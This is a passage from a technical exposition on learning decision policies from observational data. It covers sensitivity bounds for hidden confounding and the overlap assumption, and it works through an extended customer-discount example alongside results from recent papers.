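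Outside evidence, where it exists, is a better guide to choosing Λ. In *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied a job-training programme that had randomised eligibility. The randomisation gave a separate lower bound on the effect of training, and they chose the smallest Λ whose lower bound was no higher than that one. Similarly, if a trial at the firm found that 54 per cent of high-risk customers stayed without a discount, Λ would have to be at least 2.

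Without such evidence, the firm can still find the Λ at which its decision changes. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* describes this as a common strategy. Here the decision changes at Λ = 5/3, so the firm would ask whether private knowledge could have raised some customers' odds of a discount from 4 to 6.67, which means raising their chance from 80 per cent to 87 per cent. That does not require much confounding, so the firm should hesitate to rely on its 20-point gain.

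### Improving on a baseline policy

*Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) uses the sensitivity model to learn policies. The analyst chooses a baseline policy, such as the standard of care or "discount no one", and the method picks the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall from that baseline. Kallus and Zhou call this shortfall regret, whereas Athey and Wager measure regret from the best policy in the class.

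The method uses the weighting formula, but the weight for a record whose action had propensity e can be anything from 1 + (1/e − 1)/Λ to 1 + Λ(1/e − 1), instead of exactly 1/e. With Λ = 2, the usual weight of 1.25 for a high-risk customer with a discount can be anything from 1.125 to 1.5. For each candidate policy, the method sorts the records by how unfavourable they are to the policy. It gives the most unfavourable records their highest weights and the rest their lowest, and searches for the cut-off between the two groups that makes the policy look worst. It then adjusts the policy to perform better under those weights and repeats the process.

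The baseline's shortfall from itself is zero under any weights. If the baseline is one of the permitted policies, the method can therefore always choose it over a policy that might do worse. Kallus and Zhou prove that, if Λ is large enough to cover the true confounding, the chosen policy does no worse than the baseline, apart from a sampling error that shrinks like 1/√n.

Because Λ must cover every customer, a few exceptional ones can make it very large. Kallus and Zhou also give a version for hidden confounding that mainly affects such customers. It keeps the limit on each weight and adds a cap on the average departure from the usual weights. In their experiments, the cap was a half or a quarter of the average departure that the individual limits would allow.

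In simulations with 200 records and a true Λ of 1.5, two standard methods that assume ignorability did worse than the robust ones. A more realistic test used the Women's Health Initiative, which ran an observational study and a randomised trial of hormone replacement therapy side by side. The observational study had suggested that the therapy cut coronary heart disease by 40 to 50 per cent, but in the trial, women on the therapy had more heart disease. Kallus and Zhou learned policies from 48,458 women in the observational study and tested them on 13,594 in the trial. Their outcome was systolic blood pressure minus an artificial bonus for treatment, varied from 0.5 to 1.5 points, to represent the therapy's other benefits.

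With a bonus of 0.93, the policies that assumed ignorability did worse than treating nobody, while the robust policy did better than treating nobody for some values of Λ. With a small bonus, the robust policy avoided harm, but there was nothing to gain. With a bonus above 1, it withheld treatment that would have helped and did worse than the ordinary weighting method.

The choice of Λ mattered even within a narrow range. A policy trained with Λ = 1.05 could do much worse than the baseline if the true value was between 1.1 and 1.2, while one trained with Λ = 1.14 was safe up to 1.2. Kallus and Zhou thought this range relevant because leaving out most measured variables changed the odds of treatment by factors between 0.8 and 1.2. (A factor of 0.8 strictly calls for Λ = 1.25, since 1/0.8 = 1.25.) Leaving out age changed the odds by more, so their choice relies on the judgement that no unmeasured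 variable mattered as much as age.

### Sharp bounds and better estimates

A bound is sharp if no tighter one is valid under the same assumptions. Jin and colleagues say that Kallus and Zhou's bound is loose and makes the resulting policies too cautious. But *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* describes the same bound as sharp for improvement over a baseline, as do Kallus and Zhou in the journal version of their paper, *Minimax-Optimal Policy Learning Under Unobserved Confounding*.

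The discount example supports Jin and colleagues. Kallus and Zhou require the weights for each action to add up correctly over the whole population, but not within each risk group. The worst case can therefore include weights that imply the wrong mix of high- and low-risk customers, even though the firm knows the mix exactly. With Λ = 1.25, "discount the high-risk customers only" is certain to keep at least 6 more customers in every 100 than "discount no one", but Kallus and Zhou's bound guarantees only about 3. Their bound stops guaranteeing any improvement at a Λ of about 1.36, while the sharp bound guarantees some improvement until Λ reaches 5/3.

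The sharp bound has a simple form even for an outcome such as revenue. The worst case for people who did not receive an action is a weighted average of the recorded outcomes of similar people who did. The lowest 1/(1 + Λ) of these outcomes count Λ times as much as usual, and the rest count 1/Λ times as much. With Λ = 2, the lowest third counts double and the other two thirds count half. The analyst therefore no longer has to search for the worst weights for each candidate policy.

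Both newer papers combine this formula with corrections like those in the doubly robust estimate. Jin and colleagues' method can therefore use models that converge slowly. But they say Kallus and Zhou's method needs propensity estimates that converge quickly to reach its best guarantee.

*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* compares the methods on simulated data, giving each robust method the true Λ. The table shows the average improvement over choosing actions at random.

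| True Λ | Doubly robust, assuming ignorability | Kallus and Zhou | Sharp and efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.30 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| 6 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

The ordinary method did best when confounding was mild, so protecting against confounding can lead to a worse policy. When confounding was strong, the new method did far better, partly because of its better bound and estimator and partly because it has a different objective. It maximises the worst-case value without using a baseline, whereas Kallus and Zhou's method reverts to the baseline as Λ grows.

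In the same paper, the researchers tested the methods on data from a stroke trial with four treatment options. To create confounding, they deleted 60 per cent of the untreated patients with above-average blood pressure and 60 per cent of the aspirin patients with below-average pressure, then removed blood pressure from the data. The new method produced the best policy when Λ was set to 24. But if the treatment groups were of similar size and about half the patients had above-average pressure, the deletions correspond to a Λ of only about 2. The Λ that performs best in a test therefore doesn't necessarily match the actual amount of confounding, and a firm without trial data couldn't find that Λ.

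### Worst-case value or worst-case improvement

*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* treats maximising the worst-case value and maximising the worst-case improvement over a baseline as equivalent. Jin and colleagues show that they can differ once Λ exceeds 1. Maximising the worst-case value means comparing the lowest possible outcome under each action. Maximising the worst-case improvement over "discount no one" means comparing the lowest possible outcome under the discount to the highest possible outcome without it.

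For high-risk customers with Λ = 2, the lowest possible stay rates are 0.45 with the discount and 0.18 without it, so maximising worst-case value selects the discount. But the stay rate without the discount could be as high as 0.54, which is above 0.45, so maximising worst-case improvement selects no discount, the right choice in the second world.

Worst-case value also tends to be higher for whichever action the managers took most often, because fewer of that action's outcomes are missing. With no limit on Λ, it is 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.40 for the discount and 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06 for no discount. If the discounted customers had stayed at a rate of only 0.20 and the others at 0.60, the values would be 0.16 and 0.12, and the discount would still rank higher.

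In Jin and colleagues' study of Head Start, an American preschool programme, the choice of criterion changed which children were selected. The standard method enrolled no children, while their robust method gave priority to children from poorer families whose mothers had less education. A policy chosen for its worst-case improvement over enrolling nobody could not have added these children, because a worst-case effect is never larger than the ordinary estimate. The robust method's choice therefore isn't evidence that Head Start helps them.

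Choosing a policy by its worst-case improvement favours the baseline. If the firm's baseline were "discount everyone", this method would keep the discount for high-risk customers at any Λ, since a benefit is always consistent with the records. Jin and colleagues contrast this method with Pu and Zhang's rule, which is to act when the largest possible gain exceeds the largest possible loss. With Λ = 2, a discount for high-risk customers could gain up to 37 points or lose up to 9, so the firm would offer it under this rule.

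Worst-case improvement is cautious in Kallus and Zhou's method partly because the bound is loose, and sharp bounds remove that part of the caution. The rest reflects a real possibility of harm, as the second world shows. Whether to accept that risk depends on the baseline. A hospital has good reason to demand strong evidence before it abandons a proven treatment. "Discount no one" is not proven in this way, and if ignorability holds, choosing it gives up 20 points among high-risk customers. A firm with that baseline would do better to test the discount on some of those customers than to rely on worst-case improvement.

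Joshi and colleagues use the average outcome of current decisions as a baseline. The firm knows this number exactly, 0.67, and confounding doesn't affect it. Subtracting it from each policy's worst-case value doesn't change the ranking, but it shows whether the best policy is certain to improve on current practice. "Discount the high-risk customers only" passes this test until Λ reaches about 1.8.

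They also tighten the bounds without choosing a Λ, by adding data from an experiment that measured only some of the characteristics in the records. In one constructed case, 81 per cent of people belonged to a certain subgroup and would have a good outcome under a given action. The lower bound on that share was 40.5 per cent using the records alone and 76.5 per cent with the experiment added.

### Using the decision-maker's intention

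Kallus and Zhou's baseline must depend only on X, so their guarantee does not cover managers who act on private knowledge. *Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet, 2024) uses that knowledge. Before applying a policy, the organisation asks the decision-maker what they would do, and treats the answer as one more characteristic.

In the second world, high-risk customers do worse on average under the action the managers chose for them, whether or not that was a discount. The best policy for this group is therefore to reverse the managers' choice, so that the 400 stay at a rate of 0.60 without a discount and the other 100 at a rate of 0.50 with one:

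0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.58

Withholding the discount from all high-risk customers gives 0.54, and following the managers gives 0.46. More generally, Stensrud and colleagues prove that the best policy using both X and the intended action is at least as good as both the best policy using X alone and the decision-makers' own choices. If ignorability holds, using the intended action doesn't improve the best policy, because people with the same X have the same average potential outcomes whatever the manager intended.

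The firm could not discover this policy from its records. In the first world, which has the same records, reversing the managers' choice gives 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.34, far worse than the 0.50 from discounting all high-risk customers. The missing information has to come from outside, for example from a trial that randomises the discount among high-risk customers. If 54 per cent stay without a discount, the firm can subtract the part it already knows, the 100 customers who stayed at a rate of 0.30:

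(0.54 − 0.2 × 0.30) / 0.8 = 0.60

The trial's other arm gives the rate for the 100 customers the managers passed over. If 50 per cent of the customers in that arm stay with a discount, that rate is (0.50 − 0.8 × 0.50)/0.2 = 0.50. The trial doesn't have to record what the managers intended, but its customers must come from the same population as the records.

The firm can also avoid these divisions by comparing stay rates directly. When a manager intends a discount, the firm compares the recorded stay rate of 0.46 with the trial's rate without a discount, 0.54, and overrides the manager because 0.54 is higher. When a manager intends no discount, the firm compares 0.46 with the trial's rate with a discount, 0.50, and again overrides the manager. This works because the managers' policy and "no discount" differ only for customers to whom the managers would have given a discount.

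Sampling error can still cause mistakes, especially for the smaller group. Dividing by 0.2 multiplies the trial's error by five, so a standard error of 2 points in the discount arm becomes 10 points for the 100 customers the managers passed over. Managers may also change their answers once they learn that the software does the opposite of what they say. Stensrud and colleagues suggest asking managers what they would have done before they heard the study's results, though they may not be able to answer accurately.

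### Instruments and proxies

Other methods replace ignorability with different assumptions about the hidden confounder. An instrument, such as the judges' rota, must be unrelated to the hidden factors and affect the outcome only through the action. Jin and colleagues point out that credible instruments are hard to find, and that one with only two values usually identifies the average effect only for people whose action it changes, and nobody can tell in advance which new customers those are. Proxy methods use imperfect measurements of the confounder. If the hidden factor is dissatisfaction, one proxy might be the number of complaints a manager saw, and another a satisfaction survey that managers never saw. The complaints must be related to staying only through dissatisfaction and the discount, neither the discount nor the complaints can influence the survey answers, and both measurements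 must vary enough with dissatisfaction to reveal its effects. Stensrud and colleagues note that when either approach identifies the average outcome of each action at each X, it can replace the trial in their calculation. The firm cannot fully confirm these assumptions from its records either, so an instrument or a proxy helps only when its assumptions are easier to defend than ignorability.

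## Overlap: every action must have had a chance

Even if ignorability holds, the firm can learn about an action only from customers who received it. If managers never offered a discount to a certain kind of customer, the records do not show how such customers respond to one. If managers offered it to only a handful, any estimate of their response is very uncertain.

### Three versions of the assumption

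Overlap requires e(a | x) > 0 for every action under study at every relevant x. Strict overlap requires every propensity to be at least η, for some fixed η > 0. The firm meets this condition with η = 0.2, since its propensities are 0.8 and 0.2.

The difference matters when X takes many values. Suppose risk is a score spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a customer's chance of a discount equals the score. Everyone with a score above zero has some chance of a discount, so overlap holds. But whatever η we choose, some customers have scores below it, so strict overlap fails. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, point out that a single characteristic can cause this failure. If it is normally distributed both among people who received the action and among those who did not, strict overlap fails unless the two distributions are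 identical, because any difference between them makes one group vastly outnumber the other far enough out in the tails.

A third version applies to a single policy and requires a positive propensity only for the actions that the policy takes, as the weighting formula implies. Similarly, to learn whether past discounts helped the customers who received them, the firm only needs those customers to have had some chance of not receiving one.

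*Policy learning "without" overlap* (2022) applies this idea to the search for a policy. The guarantee for its method depends only on overlap for the best policy in the class. This condition is weaker than strict overlap, but the firm can't check it in advance because it doesn't know which policy is best. If the best policy offers a discount to a group that managers never offered one, the guarantee is useless.

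### Forbidden actions and rare ones

Some actions are missing from the records because a rule or a medical reason rules them out. Hospitals avoid giving penicillin to patients with a known severe allergy, and a lender with a strict cut-off never approves anyone below it. The true propensity in these cases is zero, so more records of the same kind would not help.

Other actions are missing by chance. If managers give a discount to 1 per cent of a group and the file contains 100 of its members, the probability that none of them received a discount is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. More records would eventually include members who did.

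The file looks the same in both cases. If none of 100 customers received a discount, the true propensity could be anything from zero to about 3 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. To find out which case applies, the analyst has to read the rules or ask the people who made the decisions.

The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) also raises the philosophical difficulty that if a unit was certain to receive one action, its potential outcome under the other may not be meaningful. This hardly matters for the allergic patients, because no acceptable policy would give them the drug, and the analyst can leave them out of the comparison. It matters more for the lender's rejected applicants, because the lender could easily lend to someone just below its cut-off and would like to know whether that person would repay.

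### Why small propensities hurt

In the weighting formula, a record whose action had a propensity of 0.01 counts as 100 people. Suppose the managers had discounted only 5 of the 500 low-risk customers, instead of 100, and 4 of the 5 stayed. The estimated value of "discount everyone" is still (200/0.8 + 4/0.01)/1,000 = 0.65. If one more of the 5 had left, the estimate would be 0.55.

For a policy that picks one action at each X, the smallest variance we can generally expect from n records is about:

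(1/n) × ( E[ σ²(X) / e(π(X) | X) ] + Var(μ(X)) )

Here μ(X) and σ²(X) are the mean and variance of the outcome at X under the policy's action. D'Amour and colleagues give the corresponding formula for the average effect. In large samples, a method can do better only by making further assumptions, for instance about how outcomes depend on X.

The first term divides by the propensity. For a yes-or-no outcome, σ² is the rate times one minus the rate, which is 0.25 for high-risk customers with a discount and 0.16 for low-risk ones. With the firm's actual propensities, the first term for "discount everyone" is 0.5 × 0.25/0.8 + 0.5 × 0.16/0.2 = 0.56. If the low-risk propensity falls to 0.01, the term rises to 8.16. This raises the standard error of the policy's value from 2.4 to 9.0 percentage points, and the firm would need about 14 times as many customers to restore the original precision. For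 "discount the high-risk customers only", the standard error stays at 1.6 points, because that policy gives no discounts to low-risk customers.

The doubly robust estimate has the same weakness. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* that the variance of its score at each X grows in proportion to one over the propensity. An accurate outcome model removes only the predictable part of the error, so the unpredictable part of each of the five customers' behaviour is still multiplied by a hundred.

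A policy's value can therefore be identified even when it can't be estimated precisely enough to be useful. With unlimited data, a propensity of 0.01 would be enough to determine the value of "discount everyone" exactly, but with 1,000 customers the firm can't tell whether that value is 0.55 or 0.75. The problem is worse in the example with the evenly spread risk score. The policy's value is still identified, but the variance formula gives no finite answer because the average of 1/score between 0 and 1 is infinite. Strict overlap prevents this by limiting the formula's first term to at most the largest σ² divided by η.

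The noise also affects which policy the firm chooses. With five discounted low-risk customers and a true stay rate of 0.80, the chance that all five stay is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. The discount then appears to raise their stay rate from 0.90 to 1.00, so the firm gives it to everyone, although the discount lowers their rate by 10 points. With 100 discounted low-risk customers, the chance of this mistake is about 1 per cent. Liu and colleagues give a similar example, in which the better of two policies is well represented in the data and the worse one is not. With 1,000 people, the learning algorithm picks the worse policy 36.5 per cent of the time.

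### How outcome models hide the gap

The regression formula doesn't divide by the propensity, so a fitted outcome model gives a value even where nobody received the action. Suppose managers gave discounts only to customers with risk scores above 0.5. Among these customers, the stay rate fell in a straight line from 0.70 at a score of 0.5 to 0.50 at a score of 1. A linear model extends the line and predicts a stay rate of 0.90 for customers with a score of 0 who are given a discount. A finely divided decision tree uses the average of the nearest group with data and predicts about 0.70.

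Both models can fit the records well, but held-out records can't show which is right below 0.5, because they contain no discounted customers there either. The linear model's standard error may be small, since its calculation assumes that the line stays straight. The doubly robust correction has no matching records below 0.5, so the doubly robust estimate there is the outcome model's prediction.

Extrapolation can be reasonable if the analyst has good reason to trust the model. D'Amour and colleagues note that if the effect is the same for everyone, overlap in one part of the population is enough to estimate it. But a firm that wants to target its discounts presumably expects the effect to vary. If it had discounted only high-risk customers and assumed the same 20-point gain for low-risk ones, it would have predicted an impossible stay rate of 1.10 for the low-risk group.

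### Experiments with weak overlap

*Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits* (Girard, Bibaut and colleagues, 2025) varied overlap in a simulation. The behaviour policy strongly favoured some actions in each situation but chose uniformly at random a fraction ε of the time, so with K actions every propensity was at least ε/K. For example, five actions and ε = 0.1 would give a minimum of 2 per cent. The researchers lowered ε, changed nothing else, and calculated the exact value of the policy that each method learned.

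The paper compares weighting, an outcome model, the doubly robust method and its own method, which caps large weights and penalises policies whose estimated value is uncertain. Every method learned worse policies as the minimum fell. The paper's own method did best throughout, most clearly at moderate levels of overlap. When the minimum was extremely small, the problem was difficult for all four methods.

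Liu and colleagues simulated weak overlap with a behaviour policy that usually chose the best of three actions for each person and rarely chose the other two. They varied the number of records from 400 to 1,000. Weighting alone produced the worst policies, which did not improve with more records. The doubly robust method did better, but it still chose inferior actions more often than a version that ignored the largest weights.

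Going from 400 to 1,000 records normally reduces a standard error by only about 37 per cent, so the lack of improvement doesn't mean that more data never helps. Both simulations were also easier than most real problems, because ignorability held by design and the researchers knew the true propensities.

### More variables, less overlap

Adding variables to X often makes ignorability more credible, because some confounders that were hidden are now recorded. D'Amour and colleagues show that adding variables also makes overlap harder to satisfy, because the more an analyst knows about each customer, the better they can predict what the managers did.

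Suppose strict overlap holds with η = 0.1, so that every customer's propensity to receive the discount lies between 0.1 and 0.9. The best possible classifier guesses the more likely action for each customer, and it is right at most 90 per cent of the time, whatever variables it uses.

Small differences between the groups can add up to break this limit. Suppose customers with and without a discount differ by 0.1 standard deviations on each of many independent variables, and we add the variables together. With 100 variables, the average totals differ by 10 and each total has a standard deviation of 10, so guessing a customer's group from the total is right about 69 per cent of the time. With 1,000 variables, the gap is 100 and the standard deviation is about 32, so the guess is right about 94 per cent of the time, which is impossible under strict overlap with η = 0.1.

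D'Amour and colleagues turn this into an exact bound. If the variables are independent with variance 1 in each group, the squared gaps between the group means can add up to at most:

1/(η(1 − η)) − 4 = 7.11

This total stays the same as the number of variables, p, grows, so the average gap can be at most √7.11/√p, or about 2.67/√p. That is 0.27 for 100 variables and 0.027 for 10,000. An average gap of 0.1 is impossible with more than 711 variables. Collecting more records doesn't relax the bound, because the bound describes the whole population.

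A few variables can still differ a lot if the others are almost perfectly balanced. The bound is also looser when variables are correlated, since ten measures of income contain less information about a customer than ten unrelated facts. If a few underlying factors account for most of the variation, the average gap the bound permits need not shrink as the analyst adds variables.

Strict overlap is easier to defend if the action depended on only a few variables or on a summary of them. If the managers looked only at the risk group, the propensities remain 0.8 and 0.2 even if the firm records thousands of other characteristics. D'Amour and colleagues prove that strict overlap in such a summary guarantees strict overlap in the full set of variables.

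The drawback is that ignorability must hold given the summary alone. Suppose the firm assumes that its managers used only 3 of 1,000 recorded variables. The other 997 then don't help remove confounding, so the firm can't cite them as a reason to believe in ignorability and has to argue that the three variables are enough.

### What overlap checks can find

Analysts usually begin by plotting the estimated propensities for each action and looking for values near zero. Girard and colleagues averaged the lowest and highest action probabilities across situations, which showed how far the behaviour policy concentrated on a few actions. Another check is how accurately a classifier can predict the action. If it is 99 per cent accurate in the population, a bound proved by D'Amour and colleagues implies that at most (1 − 0.99)/0.1 = 10 per cent of customers have propensities between 0.1 and 0.9.

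These checks can mislead when the propensity model is inaccurate. If the firm never discounts customers in arrears but the model leaves out arrears, it may estimate those customers' propensity at 0.2 when the true value is 0. Conversely, a very flexible model fitted to a small sample can produce estimates near 0 or 1 when the true propensities are moderate.

The effective sample size measures how much the weights reduce precision. It is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, and it approximates the number of equally weighted records that would be as informative. The table shows it for "discount everyone" with different numbers of discounted low-risk customers.

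| Low-risk customers with a discount | Largest weight | Effective sample size | Sum of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 500 | 5 | 320 | 1,000 |
| 5 of 500 | 100 | 20 | 1,000 |
| None of 500 | 1.25 | 400 | 500 |

With five discounted low-risk customers, the firm has 405 discounted records, but their effective sample size is only about 20. With none, the effective sample size rises to 400, the best figure in the table, even though no discounted record represents the low-risk half of the population. The sum of the weights reveals this gap because it should be close to the total number of customers but falls short. Analysts who rescale the weights to add up to one can't make this check.

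An analyst can also search for uncovered subgroups. *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies* (2019) develops a method for describing the region with good overlap in terms that decision makers can understand. Managers could then explain whether a gap comes from a rule or from chance. The method requires both moderate propensities and that X lie where the population is reasonably concentrated, because a model can assign a propensity of 0.4 to a combination of characteristics that never occurs in the population. A short description still can't cover every gap, since twenty yes-or-no characteristics define more than a million groups, most of which would be empty in the firm's file.

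Good results on all these checks can also be a sign that X is missing a confounder. If the firm deleted the risk group from its file, every customer would have a propensity of 0.5 and every discounted record a weight of 2. The effective sample size would be 500, the maximum for 500 discounted records. But the estimated value of "discount everyone" would be 0.56, the raw stay rate of the discounted customers, instead of 0.65.

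## Learning policies where some actions were rarely or never taken

Suppose the firm's managers had never offered a discount to a low-risk customer. The high-risk half of the table is unchanged. All 500 low-risk customers paid full price, and 450 of them stayed.

The value of "discount the high-risk customers only" is still identified at 0.70. The value of "discount everyone" is 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × q, where q is the rate at which low-risk customers would stay if they had a discount. Since q could be anything from 0 to 1, this value lies between 0.25 and 0.75.

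The firm can therefore evaluate the high-risk policy, but to find the best policy it also has to know something about every other policy. "Discount everyone" is best if q exceeds 0.90, and the records contain no information about q.

They do rule out some policies. "Discount no one" has a value of 0.60, and "discount the low-risk customers only" has a value of at most 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65. "Discount the high-risk customers only" is therefore within 5 points of the best policy, while "discount everyone" could fall 45 points short. A firm that can't learn q would reasonably choose to discount only the high-risk customers.

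### Narrowing the population or the choice of policies

Trimming means dropping people for whom one of the actions was very unlikely, for example everyone whose propensity is below 0.1 or above 0.9. In the discount example, this removes every low-risk customer. The firm learns that a discount raises the stay rate of the remaining customers from 0.30 to 0.50. Trimming needs no new assumption about outcomes, but the average effect now describes only the remaining customers, and the firm still has to decide what to do about the ones it dropped.

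Alternatively, the firm can keep all customers but allow a policy to take an action only where that action's propensity was at least some threshold τ. With τ = 0.1, low-risk customers must pay full price, so the firm only has to choose an action for the high-risk group, which it can do from its records. The chosen policy has zero regret among the permitted policies, but an excluded policy could still be worth 5 points more.

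When the actions are texts or images, almost every action is rare. A company whose AI system writes a separate retention message for each customer may never send the same message twice. In *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data*, Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues (2026) sort such actions into a few types. They look for types that predict the outcome and that the old system used across many kinds of customer. Their method then learns which type suits each customer, again allowing only types with a propensity of at least τ. The old system then writes messages until it produces one of the chosen type. With τ = 0.05, this takes at most 20 attempts on average.

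Reusing the old system keeps the estimate valid, because the records show how customers responded to that system's usual mix of messages within each type, and a different writer might produce a better or worse mix. In the paper's text-generation experiments, the learned policies consistently improved on the old system. But the method can't identify the best message within a type or evaluate a type that the old system never wrote.

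### Capping the weights

Clipping caps the weight of any one record. In the earlier case where 5 of the 500 low-risk customers received a discount and 4 of them stayed, each of the five counts as 100 people. With a cap of 20, whether one of them stays changes the estimated value of "discount everyone" by 2 percentage points instead of 10. But the estimate falls from 0.65 to (250 + 4 × 20)/1,000 = 0.33, because the five records now represent only 100 people and the other 400 low-risk customers are counted as if they had left.

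The meaning of a zero depends on how the firm codes the outcome. If staying is 1 and leaving is 0, the calculation treats the 400 customers as if they had left. If staying is 0 and leaving is −1, it treats them as if they had stayed. Under the second coding, "discount everyone" scores −0.27 and "discount the high-risk customers only" scores about −0.30, so changing only the coding reverses the recommendation.

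The cap biases the doubly robust estimate less, because it shrinks only the correction to the outcome model. Suppose the model predicts a stay rate of 0.70 for low-risk customers with a discount. The five records raise the estimated value from 0.60 to 0.65 without the cap, but only to 0.61 with it. The remaining bias depends on how wrong the outcome model is, so clipping works best when that model is good and few weights are extreme. Clipping cannot help if no low-risk customer received a discount, because there are then no records to weight.

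### Penalising uncertain policies

The pessimistic method in *Policy learning "without" overlap* keeps the full weights and changes how the search ranks policies. Instead of the policy with the highest estimated value, it picks the one with the highest lower confidence bound:

π̂ = the policy π in Π that maximises V̂(π) − R(π)

Here V̂(π) is the doubly robust estimate and R(π) is a margin of error that is large when π takes actions that had small propensities. The paper constructs R so that, with high probability, |V̂(π) − V(π)| ≤ R(π) for every policy in the class at once.

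Suppose all five discounted low-risk customers had stayed. The estimates would be 0.75 for "discount everyone" and 0.70 for "discount the high-risk customers only", so an ordinary search would choose to discount everyone. The standard errors would be 0.090 and 0.016. With a margin of two standard errors, the lower bounds would be 0.57 and 0.67, so the pessimistic search would choose to discount only the high-risk customers.

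If π* is the best policy in the class, the guarantee is V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ 2R(π*). The proof has three steps:

V(π̂) ≥ V̂(π̂) − R(π̂) (the margin covers the error for π̂)

≥ V̂(π*) − R(π*) (π̂ has the highest lower bound)

≥ V(π*) − 2R(π*) (the margin covers the error for π*)

The final bound on the shortfall depends only on the propensities of the actions that the best policy, π*, takes. If these are all at least C, the shortfall shrinks like √(d/(Cn)), up to logarithmic factors, where d measures the richness of the policy class. The paper proves that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case, except by logarithmic factors.

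The same proof works with any other policy in place of π*. In the no-discount variant, the learned policy therefore falls short of the best by at most 5 points plus twice the high-risk policy's margin. In one of the paper's simulations, the behaviour policy chose among five actions, taking the best 10 per cent of the time and the second-best 80 per cent. Both the ordinary and the pessimistic method missed the best action, but the pessimistic method could still find the second-best.

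The theorem's margin is also very wide. For the firm's 1,000 records and two risk groups, the high-risk policy's margin at 95 per cent confidence is more than 200 percentage points, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The firm would need about 15 million records for the theorem to guarantee a shortfall below 5 points. In practice, the researchers choose the size of the penalty by cross-validation, which the proof doesn't cover.

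They tested this version on 33 public classification data sets, treating each class as an action with a reward of 1 if it matched the true label and 0 otherwise, plus a little noise. A simulated learning algorithm collected the records and could take some actions less and less often as it learned. The pessimistic method did better than the ordinary one on many of the data sets, especially where propensities could fall quickly. The two performed about equally well where propensities fell slowly. The characteristics and labels were real, but because the decisions were simulated, ignorability held by design and the researchers knew every propensity.

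The method requires known propensities, which the *Globe* could provide but a firm run on managers' judgement could not. The margin depends most on the smallest propensities, which are the hardest to estimate. If 1 of 500 customers received a discount, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the propensity runs from about 0.00005 to 0.011, so the correct weight could be anywhere from about 90 to 20,000. The paper leaves estimated propensities to future work. Its margin also covers only sampling error, not hidden confounding.

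The method can also reject every policy when some propensities are exactly zero, because it assigns a value of minus infinity to any policy that takes an action with zero propensity for even one person in the records. Suppose the managers had given discounts to all the high-risk customers and none of the low-risk ones, and the firm must treat everyone alike, so it can only give everyone a discount or give no one a discount. The method rejects the first policy because no low-risk customer received a discount, and the second because every high-risk customer did.

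*Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (Wan, Li and Wu, 2026) instead fills such gaps with the worst possible outcome. "Discount everyone" then scores 0.25 and "discount no one" scores 0.45 before the margins are subtracted, so the firm can at least compare them. The method also covers goals other than the average outcome, such as the average of the worst 10 per cent of outcomes, which could matter to a hospital that wants to avoid rare disasters. For these goals, the shortfall shrinks at the same rate as for the average, but the error bound for the worst tenth is ten times as wide. The method still needs known propensities, and its rate depends on good coverage of the best policy.

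*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2026) studies policies that can defer to a safe default or an expert when the better action is unclear. A doubly robust objective extends its guarantees to cases where the propensities are unknown. Deferring is sensible when the records contain few or no examples of an action, but it doesn't reveal how that action would have turned out.

### Shifting the old propensities

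Zhao, Chambaz and colleagues (2023), in *Positivity-free Policy Learning with Observational Data*, consider policies that only change how often people receive an action. If e(x) is the propensity of a discount, the new policy multiplies its odds by a factor δ(x):

π(1 | x) = δ(x)e(x) / (δ(x)e(x) + 1 − e(x))

Doubling the odds for high-risk customers, from 4 to 8, raises their chance of a discount from 80 to 89 per cent. Doubling leaves propensities of 0 and 1 unchanged, so the policy never takes an action that the managers had no chance of taking, and consistency and ignorability are enough to identify its value. In the no-discount variant, high-risk customers would stay at a rate of 8/9 × 0.50 + 1/9 × 0.30 = 0.478. The policy's value would be 0.689, compared with 0.68 for the managers' own decisions.

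The weights also stay small. When the propensity of a discount is 0.01 and δ = 2, a discounted customer's record gets a weight of 1.98 instead of 100. The firm can therefore estimate fairly precisely what would happen if managers discounted about ten low-risk customers instead of five.

Larger changes make the estimate noisy again. To give half of the low-risk customers a discount, the firm would need δ = 99, and each of the five records would count as 50 people. An unrestricted search would push δ to extremes, because wherever the discount helps, raising its probability always raises the policy's value. The firm therefore has to cap δ, which limits how much the new policy can improve on the managers' decisions.

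Unlike the pessimistic method, this one allows the firm to estimate the propensities. Zhao and colleagues give large-sample guarantees but leave finite-sample bounds on regret as an open problem. The firm also has to accept a random policy, under which two customers with the same characteristics may pay different prices, and this may be hard to justify to the customer who pays more.

### Extending a fixed rule

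If a written rule determined every decision, all propensities are 0 or 1. Multiplying the odds then changes nothing, and the pessimistic method rejects every policy that departs from the rule. To learn about any other policy, the firm must assume something about outcomes.

A common choice is smoothness, which means that similar people have similar average outcomes under the same action. Formally, the average outcome changes by at most λ for each unit of distance between people's characteristics. Zhao and colleagues describe work by Khan and others in 2023 that used this assumption to bound a policy's value without overlap. For an action a at characteristics x, the bounds are:

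Lower bound: the largest value of μ(x′) − λ|x − x′|

Upper bound: the smallest value of μ(x′) + λ|x − x′|

Here x′ ranges over the characteristics for which the rule took action a, and μ(x′) is the average outcome recorded there.

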